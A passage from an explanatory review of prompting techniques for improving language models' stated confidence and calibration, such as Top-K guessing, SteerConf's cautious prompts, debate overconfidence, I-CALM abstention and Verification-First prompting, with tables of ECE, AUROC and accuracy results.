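| Claude 2 | 7.2 / 4.9 / 7.2 | 20.4 / 13.4 / 4.8 | 34.5 / 35.9 / 27.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.1 / 6.0 / 6.9 | 19.6 / 15.3 / 10.5 | 38.6 / 34.0 / 23.1 |
| Average | 5.7 / 4.6 / 6.2 | 22.0 / 15.3 / 8.5 | 38.2 / 36.5 / 25.6 |

With four guesses instead of one, ECE fell by more than half on SciQ and by a third on TruthfulQA, and every model improved on both. On TriviaQA, the models were only slightly overconfident to begin with, and four guesses did slightly worse than one on average, with GPT-4's ECE rising from 2.4 to 4.1.

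The paper reports no accuracy figures for these prompts, so it doesn't show whether listing several answers led to more right ones. Its closest measure is AUC, which is not the same as AUROC. Going from one guess to four lowered AUC in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, including all five on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5's AUC fell from 0.545 to 0.455. AUC can fall because fewer answers are right, because confidence ranks them less well, or both. Top-K's better ECE on TruthfulQA therefore probably came from lower stated confidence, and a user who kept only the most confident answers would have been worse off.

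Temperature scaling, a simple correction applied after the model answers, did about as well as asking for four guesses, or better. Tian and colleagues fitted it on a fifth of the questions. With a single guess, it lowered the average ECE to 7.6 on SciQ and 16.7 on TruthfulQA, compared with 8.5 and 25.6 for four guesses without scaling. However, Top-K doesn't require questions with known answers.

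Human experiments on considering the opposite inspired Top-K, but its format has the model write its first guess and the probability of that guess before its second guess. The model therefore writes the number that usually becomes its stated confidence before it has named any alternative. Asking for several probabilities is apparently enough to lower the first one, perhaps because the model has to leave some probability for the other guesses.

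A two-step version, tested only on GPT-3.5, asks for all the guesses first and for their probabilities in a second message. Going from one guess to four cut ECE on SciQ by 21.0 points (from 34.0 to 13.0) with the two-step version and by 16.9 points with the one-step version. On TruthfulQA, the two-step version cut ECE by 16.1 points and the one-step version by 18.6. Listing all the guesses before assigning probabilities may therefore improve calibration, but not consistently. With four guesses, the one-step version had the lower ECE on both datasets, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants calibrated probabilities.

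### Top-K after step-by-step reasoning

The prompts in that experiment forbade any explanation, and most users would not do that. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) combined Top-K with a chain-of-thought prompt as a comparison for their own method, which asks for different degrees of caution. They requested five guesses from GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. Each cell in the table gives the result for chain-of-thought alone and then with Top-K.

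| Questions | GPT-3.5, ECE (× 100) | GPT-3.5, AUROC | LLaMA 3, ECE (× 100) | LLaMA 3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 10.1 / 19.6 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 5.0 / 10.2 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| Professional law | 39.7 / 16.7 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 22.8 / 23.0 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| Date calculations | 23.4 / 26.1 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 13.7 / 27.5 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| StrategyQA | 22.0 / 14.0 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 11.8 / 21.1 | 0.65 / 0.55 |
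| Business ethics | 30.0 / 12.4 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 7.8 / 11.1 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Average | 25.0 / 17.8 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 12.2 / 18.6 | 0.57 / 0.54 |

Top-K prompting lowered GPT-3.5's average ECE by about 7 points but raised LLaMA 3's by about 6. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved on all five sets for GPT-3.5 and worsened on four of the five for LLaMA 3.

One likely reason is that LLaMA 3 had less overconfidence to correct. With chain-of-thought alone, it averaged 82% accuracy on these five sets, compared with 67% for GPT-3.5. It got 95% of the math problems right with an ECE of 5.0, the score it would get by claiming near certainty on every problem. Lowering its confidence there by more than a little would make its calibration worse, as lower confidence did for GPT-4 on TriviaQA. But a uniform reduction in confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, and LLaMA 3's AUROC on StrategyQA fell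 from 0.65 to 0.55. Top-K must therefore also have changed which answers were right or which ones received high confidence. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy for Top-K, so their results can't show which.

Zhou and colleagues calculated confidence in this comparison with a method called pair-rank, which relies on the order in which the model ranks its guesses. They did not simply use the percentage stated next to the top guess. The method might have caused part of the harm to LLaMA 3, and a user who reads the stated percentages might see a different result.

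The GPT-3.5 figures are less certain because the paper gives two different sets of results for the same baseline. In the comparison with Top-K, chain-of-thought has an ECE of 10.1 on GSM8K and 23.4 on the date calculations, but elsewhere the figures are 20.3 and 30.8. Compared with the second set of results, Top-K improved GPT-3.5's ECE on all five sets of questions instead of three. LLaMA 3's baseline is the same in both places, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that Top-K made LLaMA 3's calibration worse.

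Zhou and colleagues also asked the same question five times and measured how well the answers agreed. This gave an average AUROC of 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for LLaMA 3, compared with 0.65 and 0.54 for five guesses in one response. Asking separately seems to be a better way to identify unreliable answers, though it requires five times as many requests.

### A simulated panel of experts

A single prompt can also ask a model to write a discussion among several experts and then give a final answer. Zhao and colleagues tested such a prompt on GPT-3 in their paper on Fact-and-Reflection prompting. They call it "pseudo-ToT" because it imitates Tree-of-Thought prompting without the separate program that explores several lines of reasoning and chooses among them.

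The panel had a mean ECE of 33.0 and a MacroCE of 73.5, compared with 30.3 and 54.6 for the standard prompt. Its accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 60.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 329 questions.

The mean ECE averages two measures of confidence, on which the panel had opposite effects. The panel was slightly better calibrated than the standard prompt on token probability (23.4 against 25.5) but much worse on P(True) (42.7 against 35.1). As with FaR, the improvement on token probability could come merely from less predictable wording.

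Nearly all of the difference in MacroCE also comes from P(True), where the panel scored 78.9 and the standard prompt 41.5. That comparison is doubtful because the paper appears to have halved only some MacroCE values. If 41.5 was halved and 78.9 was not, the panel's comparable value is about 39.5, slightly better than the standard prompt's.

Zhao and colleagues offer one explanation of why the panel and self-consistency, which samples ten answers and takes the most common one, could harm calibration. They suggest that proposing candidates makes the context more random, and that the model may generate its final answer without considering the other candidates, whereas the confidence measurement includes them all.

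This explanation fits self-consistency better than the panel. Self-consistency draws its ten answers separately, so they are independent. In the panel, the final answer comes after the whole discussion, and the same text is in the model's context when it answers and when the researchers measure its confidence. The two methods also had opposite effects, which a single mismatch doesn't readily explain. Self-consistency made ECE much worse on token probability (35.9 against 25.5) and slightly better on P(True) (33.5 against 35.1).

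Another possible explanation is that the experts in the transcript come to agree, which makes the answer look well supported. One model wrote every part, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. But extra confidence can't be the whole explanation. With 58.5% of answers right, a P(True) of 100% for every answer would give an ECE of 41.5. The panel's ECE was higher, at 42.7, which is possible only if confidence was lower than accuracy for some groups of answers.

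The experiment doesn't establish the cause, and the effect may be small. The panel's ECE on P(True) was 7.6 points worse than the standard prompt's, but a small change of wording elsewhere in the same paper made almost as much difference. The fairest conclusion is that simulating a panel did not measurably improve GPT-3's accuracy or consistently improve its calibration.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

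Neither a list of guesses nor a panel requires the model to argue against its own answer. The closest test of such an instruction comes from a debate experiment by Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They ran it between February and May 2025 with ten models:

- from OpenAI, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini
- from Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku
- from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B
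- from DeepSeek, its chat model and a small Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1
- from Alibaba, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B

The models debated six policy motions, such as whether professors should engage in public advocacy within their field. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, so each could read the speeches from earlier rounds but not its opponent's current one. After every speech, each debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and explained the bet.

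Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the two debaters' true chances of winning add up to 100%, and two bets above 50% cannot both match those chances. Over many debates, the bets of well-calibrated debaters must average 50%, regardless of the motions or opponents. The researchers can therefore measure average overconfidence without knowing who won.

Prasad and Nguyen go further and call it mathematically impossible for both sides to claim more than a 75% chance of winning. That is a little too strong for a single debate, since each debater bets without seeing the other's latest speech and could have a legitimate reason for optimism. But the averages clearly show overconfidence. In 60 debates between different models, the mean bet rose from 72.9 after the opening to 83.3 after the closing, and both sides finished above 75 in 61.7% of the debates. When models debated copies of themselves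 and knew it, the mean rose from 64.1 to 75.2. People are overconfident too, and Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

The bets are an imperfect measure of stated confidence. Under the rules the researchers describe, a winner collects the opponent's bet and a loser forfeits its own, with no reward for a bet that equals the true chance of winning. One debater reasoned that it should bet the maximum because its copy would bet high. Such cases seem to be a minority. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the bets in the debates between copies with the debaters' private explanations, and judged 86% of the bets consistent and 12% too high.

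### Considering why the opponent could win

Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the debates between copies, but also asked each debater to think through why it will win and to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". In two other variants, they told the debater something about its opponent or its chances. The table gives the mean bets for 120 debaters per row.

| Addition to a debate between copies | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise |
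|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Switch perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Claim that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
| Statement that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |

The rise from opening to closing bet, which the paper emphasizes, shrank by almost three quarters when debaters considered the opposing case, partly because their opening bets were higher. More than half of that increase in opening bets comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average was 43 without the instruction and 60 with it. The average closing bet across all debaters was 75.2 without the instruction and 70.1 with it. Since the correct average is 50, the instruction removed about a fifth of the final overconfidence.

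The effect also varied by model. QwQ-32B's closing bet dropped from 88 to 73 and Gemma's from 86 to 73, but o3-mini's barely changed. Three of the ten models finished with higher bets than before.

Telling debaters that they faced a highly skilled opponent, without asking for opposing reasons, lowered the closing bet almost as much, to 70.6. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the content of the opposing case. A hint that they are less likely to win may be enough to lower the bet, as a plain request for caution might.

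The experiment doesn't show that considering the opposing case makes a model more accurate. The debaters had to defend assigned positions on policy, so there was no correct answer for them to find. Prasad and Nguyen asked six AI judges to decide the debates between different models, but the judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of them and gave the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the wins. The researchers considered these verdicts too unreliable for their main findings, so they couldn't test whether debaters who bet more were more likely to win. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about discrimination either, since taking five points off every closing bet would have produced the same average.

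The debate result may not carry over to factual questions, because a debater has a side to defend and an opponent who attacks it, while a model answering a trivia question has neither. In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, writing a reason against their own answer improved people's calibration on factual questions. This makes a similar effect in models plausible, but the debates don't test it.

### Switching perspective

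Debaters' bets rose less with the perspective-switching prompt than in the standard debate, but their closing bet was slightly higher, 76.7 against 75.2, so the prompt did not reduce their final overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that a third-person view is less effective in a two-sided debate than a first- or second-person one.

The prompt's design suggests another reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* for tasks such as recognizing sarcasm and dark humor. The model can answer directly, take on a role such as an expert, or simulate a discussion and answer as an outside observer. It ranks these perspectives by how confident it is of solving the question with each, then answers from the top one. In their example, the model gives the observer's perspective 85%, the expert's 70% and the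 direct one 60%, so it answers as the observer. If Prasad and Nguyen kept that step, their prompt told debaters to adopt whichever perspective made them most confident, which is almost the opposite of looking for reasons they might lose.

The prompt did better on the subjective tasks that Wang and colleagues designed it for. Over 12 such tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 64.1 on average with it and 57.9 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and Qwen 2 7B scored 68.6 and 62.1. These averages combine accuracy with F1 scores, another measure of correct classification. But Llama's accuracy at detecting sarcasm fell from 70.7% to 60.2%. Wang and colleagues used the model's confidence only to choose a perspective and did not compare it with accuracy in those results, so the higher scores do not conflict with the greater confidence that the debaters showed.

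## Telling the model to be cautious

In the debate experiment, claiming that the opponent was highly skilled lowered the models' bets almost as much as asking for opposing reasons. Zhou and colleagues told models more directly how confident to be. Their SteerConf method, released in March 2025 and later published at NeurIPS, combines a model's responses to five prompts that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". Their main results are for the combination, but someone who writes "be careful" before a question uses only one such prompt, so this section first looks at what a single prompt does.

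### One cautious prompt

The "cautious" prompt adds a note to the baseline prompt telling the model that it is making important decisions and should "avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The "very cautious" prompt adds a second note telling the model to be very cautious and to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". Neither note asks the model to check anything. The second practically determines the result, because a model can comply by reporting lower confidence without reconsidering any answers.

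An appendix shows how each prompt changed GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence on seven sets of questions when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average and range of these changes across the sets.

| Prompt | Average change (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
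| Very confident | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

The warning against confident errors had almost no effect by itself. The "confident" prompt, which tells the model to avoid giving right answers with low confidence, lowered confidence slightly more than the "cautious" one did, so changes of about one point may be unrelated to what the prompts mean. Only the explicit request for low numbers had a large effect. GPT-3.5 is old, and a newer model might respond more to a general appeal for care, but these results give little reason to expect much from "this is important, so be careful".

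Zhou and colleagues illustrate the "very cautious" prompt with GPT-3.5 on Object Counting, a set of counting questions. Under the baseline prompt, answers with a stated confidence of 100% were right about half the time. With the cautious instruction, they were right about 90% of the time, and answers at 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time. They report the improvement as 29% in AUROC and 16% in ECE. If these are percentage points, AUROC rose from about 0.50 to 0.79, and ECE (again multiplied by 100) fell from the low or mid 40s to between 26 and 30.

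The large gain in AUROC shows that the instruction helped GPT-3.5 distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than lowering its confidence in every answer by the same amount. The baseline barely distinguished them because it gave nearly every answer 100% confidence. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 gave most answers low confidence, and those it still rated highly were mostly correct.

The ECE is still considerable because, according to the appendix, mean confidence on Object Counting fell by only 17 points, from nearly 100%. That left the model about 30 points overconfident on average. The answers at both ends of the scale look well calibrated, so most of this error must lie between them.

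The paper reports ECE and AUROC for the "very cautious" prompt alone only on Object Counting, and it reports no accuracy for that prompt on any set. For the other sets, only a rough estimate is possible. GPT-3.5's average ECE under the baseline prompt was 41.8. If the model was overconfident throughout and its accuracy did not change, a 20-point drop in mean confidence could have lowered its ECE to about 22 at best. The complete five-prompt method reached 20.7, so this one-sentence prompt might provide most of the method's improvement in ECE.

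### Combining five prompts

SteerConf asks each question five times, once each with the very cautious, cautious, baseline, confident and very confident prompts. Each response contains an answer and a stated confidence, *c*₁ to *c*₅. The method then computes the mean confidence and its standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} c_l \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}(c_l-\mu)^2}$$

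From these it calculates confidence consistency, which is 1 if all five confidences are the same and gets smaller as they spread out:

$$\kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

The idea is that a model which keeps its confidence high even when told to lower it probably has a good answer. Answer consistency, κ_ans, is the share of the five responses that give the most common answer. The final confidence is the product of all three quantities:

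$$c = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{ans}} \times \kappa_{\text{conf}}$$

Suppose a model states 40% confidence under the very cautious prompt and 90% under the other four. It answers B under the "confident" prompt and A under the rest. The mean confidence is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so confidence consistency is 1/(1 + 0.20/0.80) = 0.8. Four of the five answers are the same, so answer consistency is also 0.8. The final confidence is the product of the mean and the two consistency scores, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

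The method doesn't simply return the most common answer. It looks at where the final confidence falls between the lowest and highest of the five stated confidences, and uses that position to pick one of the prompts:

$$j = \left\lfloor \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}} \times 5 \right\rfloor$$

The index *j* runs from −2 for the very cautious prompt to 2 for the very confident one. In the example, (0.512 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) × 5 = 1.12, which rounds down to 1, the index of the "confident" prompt. SteerConf therefore returns B, even though the model answered A four times out of five.

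This selection rule lowers accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 64.9% of answers right under the baseline prompt and 61.4% with SteerConf. On the math problems in GSM8K, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 69.0%. When Zhou and colleagues had SteerConf return the most common answer instead, GPT-3.5's average accuracy rose to 66.8%. LLaMA 3 showed the same pattern with smaller differences (83.1% at baseline, 82.3% with SteerConf and 83.6% with the most common answer).

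The paper recommends the original rule when calibration matters most and the majority vote when accuracy does. But the original rule's ECE is only slightly better (12.6 against 12.9 for GPT-3.5, and 7.3 against 7.8 for LLaMA 3). Its AUROC is about 0.03 higher for both models, and some of that gain may come from errors the rule itself adds. When the five answers disagree, confidence is low, and the rule sometimes returns an answer that differs from most of the five. Such answers are usually wrong, so they strengthen the link between low confidence and wrong answers, which raises AUROC.

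### Gains and failures of the combination

Without step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf lowered average ECE from 41.8 to 20.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 23.3 to 16.2 for GPT-4. With reasoning, the baselines were better and the gains were smaller. ECE fell from 29.8 to 12.7 for GPT-3.5, from 10.7 to 7.2 for GPT-4 and from 11.1 to 7.9 for LLaMA 3. These gains come from the combination, which requires five queries per question.

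Repetition alone provides part of the benefit. On the five question sets from the comparison with Top-K, SteerConf's average AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.75, barely above the 0.73 from asking the same question five times. The varied instructions made a clear difference for LLaMA 3, where AUROC was 0.75 with SteerConf and 0.65 with repetition. They helped more with ECE, which fell from 18.7 with repetition to 11.7 with SteerConf for GPT-3.5, and from 13.9 to 7.5 for LLaMA 3.

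SteerConf also made some results worse. The table shows LLaMA 3 without step-by-step reasoning, before and after.

| Questions | ECE (× 100) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 74.8 / 45.2 | 0.54 / 0.67 |
| Object Counting | 50.2 / 34.6 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| Date calculations | 37.8 / 11.8 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| StrategyQA | 26.6 / 29.3 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Business ethics | 15.0 / 26.5 | 0.42 / 0.63 |

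Calibration improved on the three sets where the baseline was worst and worsened on the other two. On business ethics, ECE nearly doubled although AUROC rose by 0.21. The final confidences separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but they matched actual accuracy less closely. On the same questions, GPT-4's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.78.

LLaMA 3's results with step-by-step reasoning show even more clearly that the benefit depends on the baseline. In the comparison that also reports accuracy, SteerConf raised ECE on the three datasets where it started below 8 (from 5.0 to 6.1 on math, 7.7 to 11.0 on sports and 7.8 to 13.6 on ethics) and lowered it on the four where it started higher. GPT-4 fits this pattern less closely. Its ECE rose on ethics and date calculations but fell on math and Object Counting, where its baseline ECE was just as low.

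Any single figure could be wrong, because the paper's tables are inconsistent on more than GPT-3.5's baseline. For LLaMA 3 on professional law, SteerConf has an ECE of 20.9 in one table and 3.3 in two others. The appendix also prints the same text for the "cautious" and "very cautious" prompts with reasoning, perhaps by mistake. The average improvement still appears in every version of the results.

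*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) provides an outside comparison, though it doesn't settle the matter. It uses SteerConf as a baseline for its own method, which relies on a model's internal activations, and reports results for three seven-billion-parameter models. On all four question sets used to test transfer, SteerConf had lower accuracy and higher ECE than ordinary prompting with worked examples.

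However, these figures may come from scaling the comparison results rather than from running SteerConf. On both HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and Math-MC, a multiple-choice math test, SteerConf's accuracy is 67.4% of the comparison prompt's for all three models, and its ECE is 2.18 times as high. Six separate measurements would be very unlikely to give the same ratios. On the reading test RACE, where the ratios vary, SteerConf was again less accurate with all three models, by between 5 and 21 points.

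### When caution has to hurt

Simple arithmetic shows how much a cautious instruction can lower confidence before it does harm. Suppose it lowers every stated confidence by *d* and changes no answers. If the model's overconfidence is *o*, the new Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{BS} - 2do + d^2$$

This follows from expanding (*p* − *d* − *y*)² for each answer, where *p* − *y* averages *o*, and it holds provided no confidence falls below zero. The score improves only if *d* is less than 2*o*. If the model is not overconfident, any reduction makes the score worse.

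The "very cautious" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 20 points. A reduction that large improves calibration only if a model is more than 10 points overconfident, as GPT-3.5 usually was. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average, so the same reduction would leave them an average of 11 points underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question in ConfidenceBench, so any uniform reduction would make its calibration worse.

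Real instructions don't lower every number equally, and better discrimination can make up for some excess caution. Still, another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how lowering confidence can stop improving calibration. They asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence before its answer instead of after it, without asking for caution. Confidence fell by 18 points on average, almost as much as with the "very cautious" prompt, but ECE improved by only 7. On StrategyQA, confidence fell by 38 points and ECE improved by 6. Baseline ECE there was about 30, and average overconfidence can't exceed ECE, so the 38-point drop must have made the model underconfident on average.

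SteerConf's formula carries a similar risk. Both consistency scores are at most 1, so the final confidence can't exceed the mean of the five stated confidences. In the worked example, even if the model had answered A all five times, the final confidence would have been 64%, compared with 90% under the baseline prompt. The lower confidence would improve calibration if such answers were right about 60% of the time, but worsen it if they were right 95% of the time.

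### Warning a model about its own optimism

A milder instruction tells the model that it may be biased and lets it decide how much to correct. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4 in July 2026 for *OptimismBench*. Their warning told the model that "AI systems often exhibit systematic optimism bias" and asked it to "actively correct for it in your estimates". It also asked the model to be objective rather than default to optimism or pessimism.

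OptimismBench measures something different from confidence in factual answers. It presents 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asks in separate queries how likely the student is to pass and how likely the student is not to pass. The two estimates should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama call the deviation Skew:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr) = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

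They interpret a positive Skew as optimism. Of the 16 models in their main comparison, 14 had a positive Skew, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

With the warning, GPT-5.4's mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias and that users can't simply eliminate the bias with a prompt.

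However, Skew doesn't really measure optimism. The second form of the equation shows that it rises when a model overstates the chance of either success or failure. In a smaller pilot, GPT-5.4 gave success an average of 54.2% and failure 55.5%, which looks more like a tendency to give high numbers to whatever the question asks about than optimism. A model could also be far too optimistic and still have a Skew of zero, if it gave success 90% and failure 10%.

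This makes the effect of the warning hard to interpret. If GPT-5.4 had followed the warning exactly, it would have lowered its estimates of success and raised its estimates of failure by similar amounts, and Skew would not have changed. If both estimates fell by 3.6 points, the change that Cho and Koshiyama report, Skew would have fallen by 7.2 points, or about 70% of its original value. Their figure of a third holds only if just one estimate fell by that amount. The warning did make GPT-5.4 give slightly lower numbers, but the experiment can't show whether those numbers were more accurate, because the scenarios are invented and have no known outcomes.

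The warning also had a small effect compared with ordinary information. Replacing one unfavorable sentence in a scenario with a favorable one moved GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points. If the warning mainly lowers estimates, it would presumably make the two Claude models less consistent, since their estimates already add up to less than 100.

### Allowing the model not to answer

Cautious instructions can also affect whether a model answers at all. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presents a prompt designed to make models say "I don't know" when they are likely to be wrong. The prompt has three parts: a request for the model to state its confidence in its answer, a scoring rule and five general norms. Under the scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The norms include "Do not make assumptions without evidence" and an instruction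 to treat all topics with humility.

Under these payoffs, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering. That is more than the 0.4 points for declining only if *p* is above 0.7, so the model should answer when it is more than 70% confident and decline otherwise. The points appear only in the prompt, and the models receive no training on them.

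A model can reduce its errors just by refusing to answer more often, so Zong and colleagues added a second stage. Whenever a model declined, they asked it for its best guess. This shows how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

The study tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. It compared I-CALM with a plain prompt and with one that only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows the results as right answers, wrong answers and refusals per 100 questions, which may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

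| Model | Plain prompt | "I don't know" when uncertain | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 / 52 / 3 | 23 / 6 / 71 | 36 / 20 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 / 44 / 0 | 48 / 23 / 30 | 48 / 23 / 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 / 66 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 22 / 23 / 55 |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini gave 32 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Its coverage (the share of questions it answered) fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. That error rate also fell from 44% to 32% for Gemini and from 68% to 52% for Llama.

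All three models refused more often on questions they would have got wrong than on those they would have got right. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its would-be wrong answers and 19% of its would-be right ones. The figures were 50% and 12% for Gemini, and 69% and 20% for Llama.

Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know" had much less predictable effects. Llama declined almost every question. GPT-5 mini avoided most of its errors but also withheld more than half of its right answers. For Gemini, this short instruction worked almost as well as the full I-CALM, and would be the sensible choice for a user who didn't also want a confidence figure.

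I-CALM did not noticeably improve any model's accuracy when forced guesses count as answers. GPT-5 mini was right on about 45% of the questions under both the plain prompt and I-CALM, while Gemini's accuracy fell from about 56% to 54% and Llama's from 31% to 27%. Zong and colleagues expected little change because they designed the prompt to help models choose which questions to answer, not to improve the answers themselves.

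An even simpler alternative is to have the model answer everything with a stated confidence and then discard the least confident answers. When Zong and colleagues did this, keeping the same share of answers as I-CALM did, the error rate was 32% for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower than I-CALM's 36%. It was 33% for Gemini, about the same as I-CALM's, and 57% for Llama, higher than I-CALM's 52%. They report that I-CALM improved the targeting of refusals by 28.7% on average across the three models, but the results varied widely. Targeting got 8% worse for GPT-5 mini and improved by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

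However, I-CALM's stated confidence was better calibrated than the discarding method's. With forced guesses included, ECE was 10.4 versus 17.2 for GPT-5 mini, 33.2 versus 38.9 for Gemini, and 44.6 versus 53.3 for Llama. I-CALM's values for Gemini and Llama are still very poor. A model can apparently decline the right questions and still state far too much confidence in the answers it gives.

Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with each part of the prompt removed in turn. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, with an error rate of 26%, and withheld many right answers. Without the norms, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong.

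Of these, the norms have the effect closest to that of a general request for care. They removed roughly eight wrong answers and three right ones per 100 questions, while ECE hardly changed (12 without them, 10 with them). SteerConf's "cautious" prompt worked less well with GPT-3.5, whose numbers barely moved. The models are years apart, but the tasks also differ. GPT-5 mini could respond to the norms by declining a question, whereas GPT-3.5 had to answer every question and could only change its stated confidence. For Gemini and Llama, adding the norms to the payoffs improved the targeting of refusals more than any other step.

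In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the complete prompt produced better-targeted refusals than versions without the norms or without the reward for declining.

The models do not seem to calculate expected payoffs, though. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure. Yet 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% under the ordinary penalty. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, far more than any answer could earn, cut the error rate to 28.5%. Even then, GPT-5 mini still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right, although declining every question would have earned the most points.

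## Asking the model to check a proposed answer

Unlike a general request for caution, some prompts give the model a specific answer to check, which may come from the user, a third party or the model's own previous reply. The results depend heavily on whether the check comes before or after the model answers, and on who appears to have proposed the answer.

### Verification-First prompting

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, had models check an arbitrary answer before solving a problem. For math problems, the answer they supplied was always 1. After the question, they wrote "I guess the answer is 1 but is possibly wrong." They then asked the model to check whether 1 satisfies the question, explain why, and then think step by step to find the correct answer. They ended the prompt with "If the answer 1 is correct," so that the model would start by testing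 that assumption. For multiple-choice questions, they supplied a random option.

Wu and Yao attribute the benefit to "reverse reasoning", from an answer back to the question. Their example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 gives the tempting but wrong answer that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first checks a price of $1 for the ball, it has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. That puts both conditions of the puzzle in writing, which makes the model more likely to find the right answer, 5 cents.

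They also offer a formal argument. Let *S*\* be the set of correct answers, which satisfy every condition of the problem. A model that reasons forward may overlook some conditions, so the answers it could give form a larger set, *S*(CoT). Checking a wrong answer reveals at least one condition that the answer violates, and the model then respects that condition, which leaves a smaller set, *S*(VF):

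$$S^* \subseteq S_{\mathrm{VF}} \subseteq S_{\mathrm{CoT}}$$

Wu and Yao conclude that a correct answer is at least as likely with Verification-First prompting as with a chain-of-thought prompt. That doesn't follow, because ruling out some wrong answers can make the remaining wrong ones more likely, as well as the correct one. Their error analysis includes problems that models, especially smaller ones, solve with the chain-of-thought prompt but not with Verification-First. In one, the model correctly rejected the proposed answer of 1 but then misread a 150% increase in a house's value as an increase to 150%. Wu and Yao accept that the method helps on average but not on every problem.

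The experiments used eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH500 (harder math problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). Each accuracy figure in the table is an average over six of the models.

| Questions | Accuracy, chain-of-thought (%) | Accuracy, Verification-First (%) | Output tokens, chain-of-thought / Verification-First |
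|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.2 | 81.0 | 366 / 534 |
| MATH500 | 48.9 | 55.5 | 808 / 1,110 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.4 | 39.8 | 739 / 902 |

Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations of model and question set. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model improved from 61.6% to 74.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter one from 90.9% to 95.8%, which removed more than half of its errors. The gains on GPQA-Diamond were much smaller, probably because those questions depend more on knowledge, and checking a random option can't supply a fact the model lacks.

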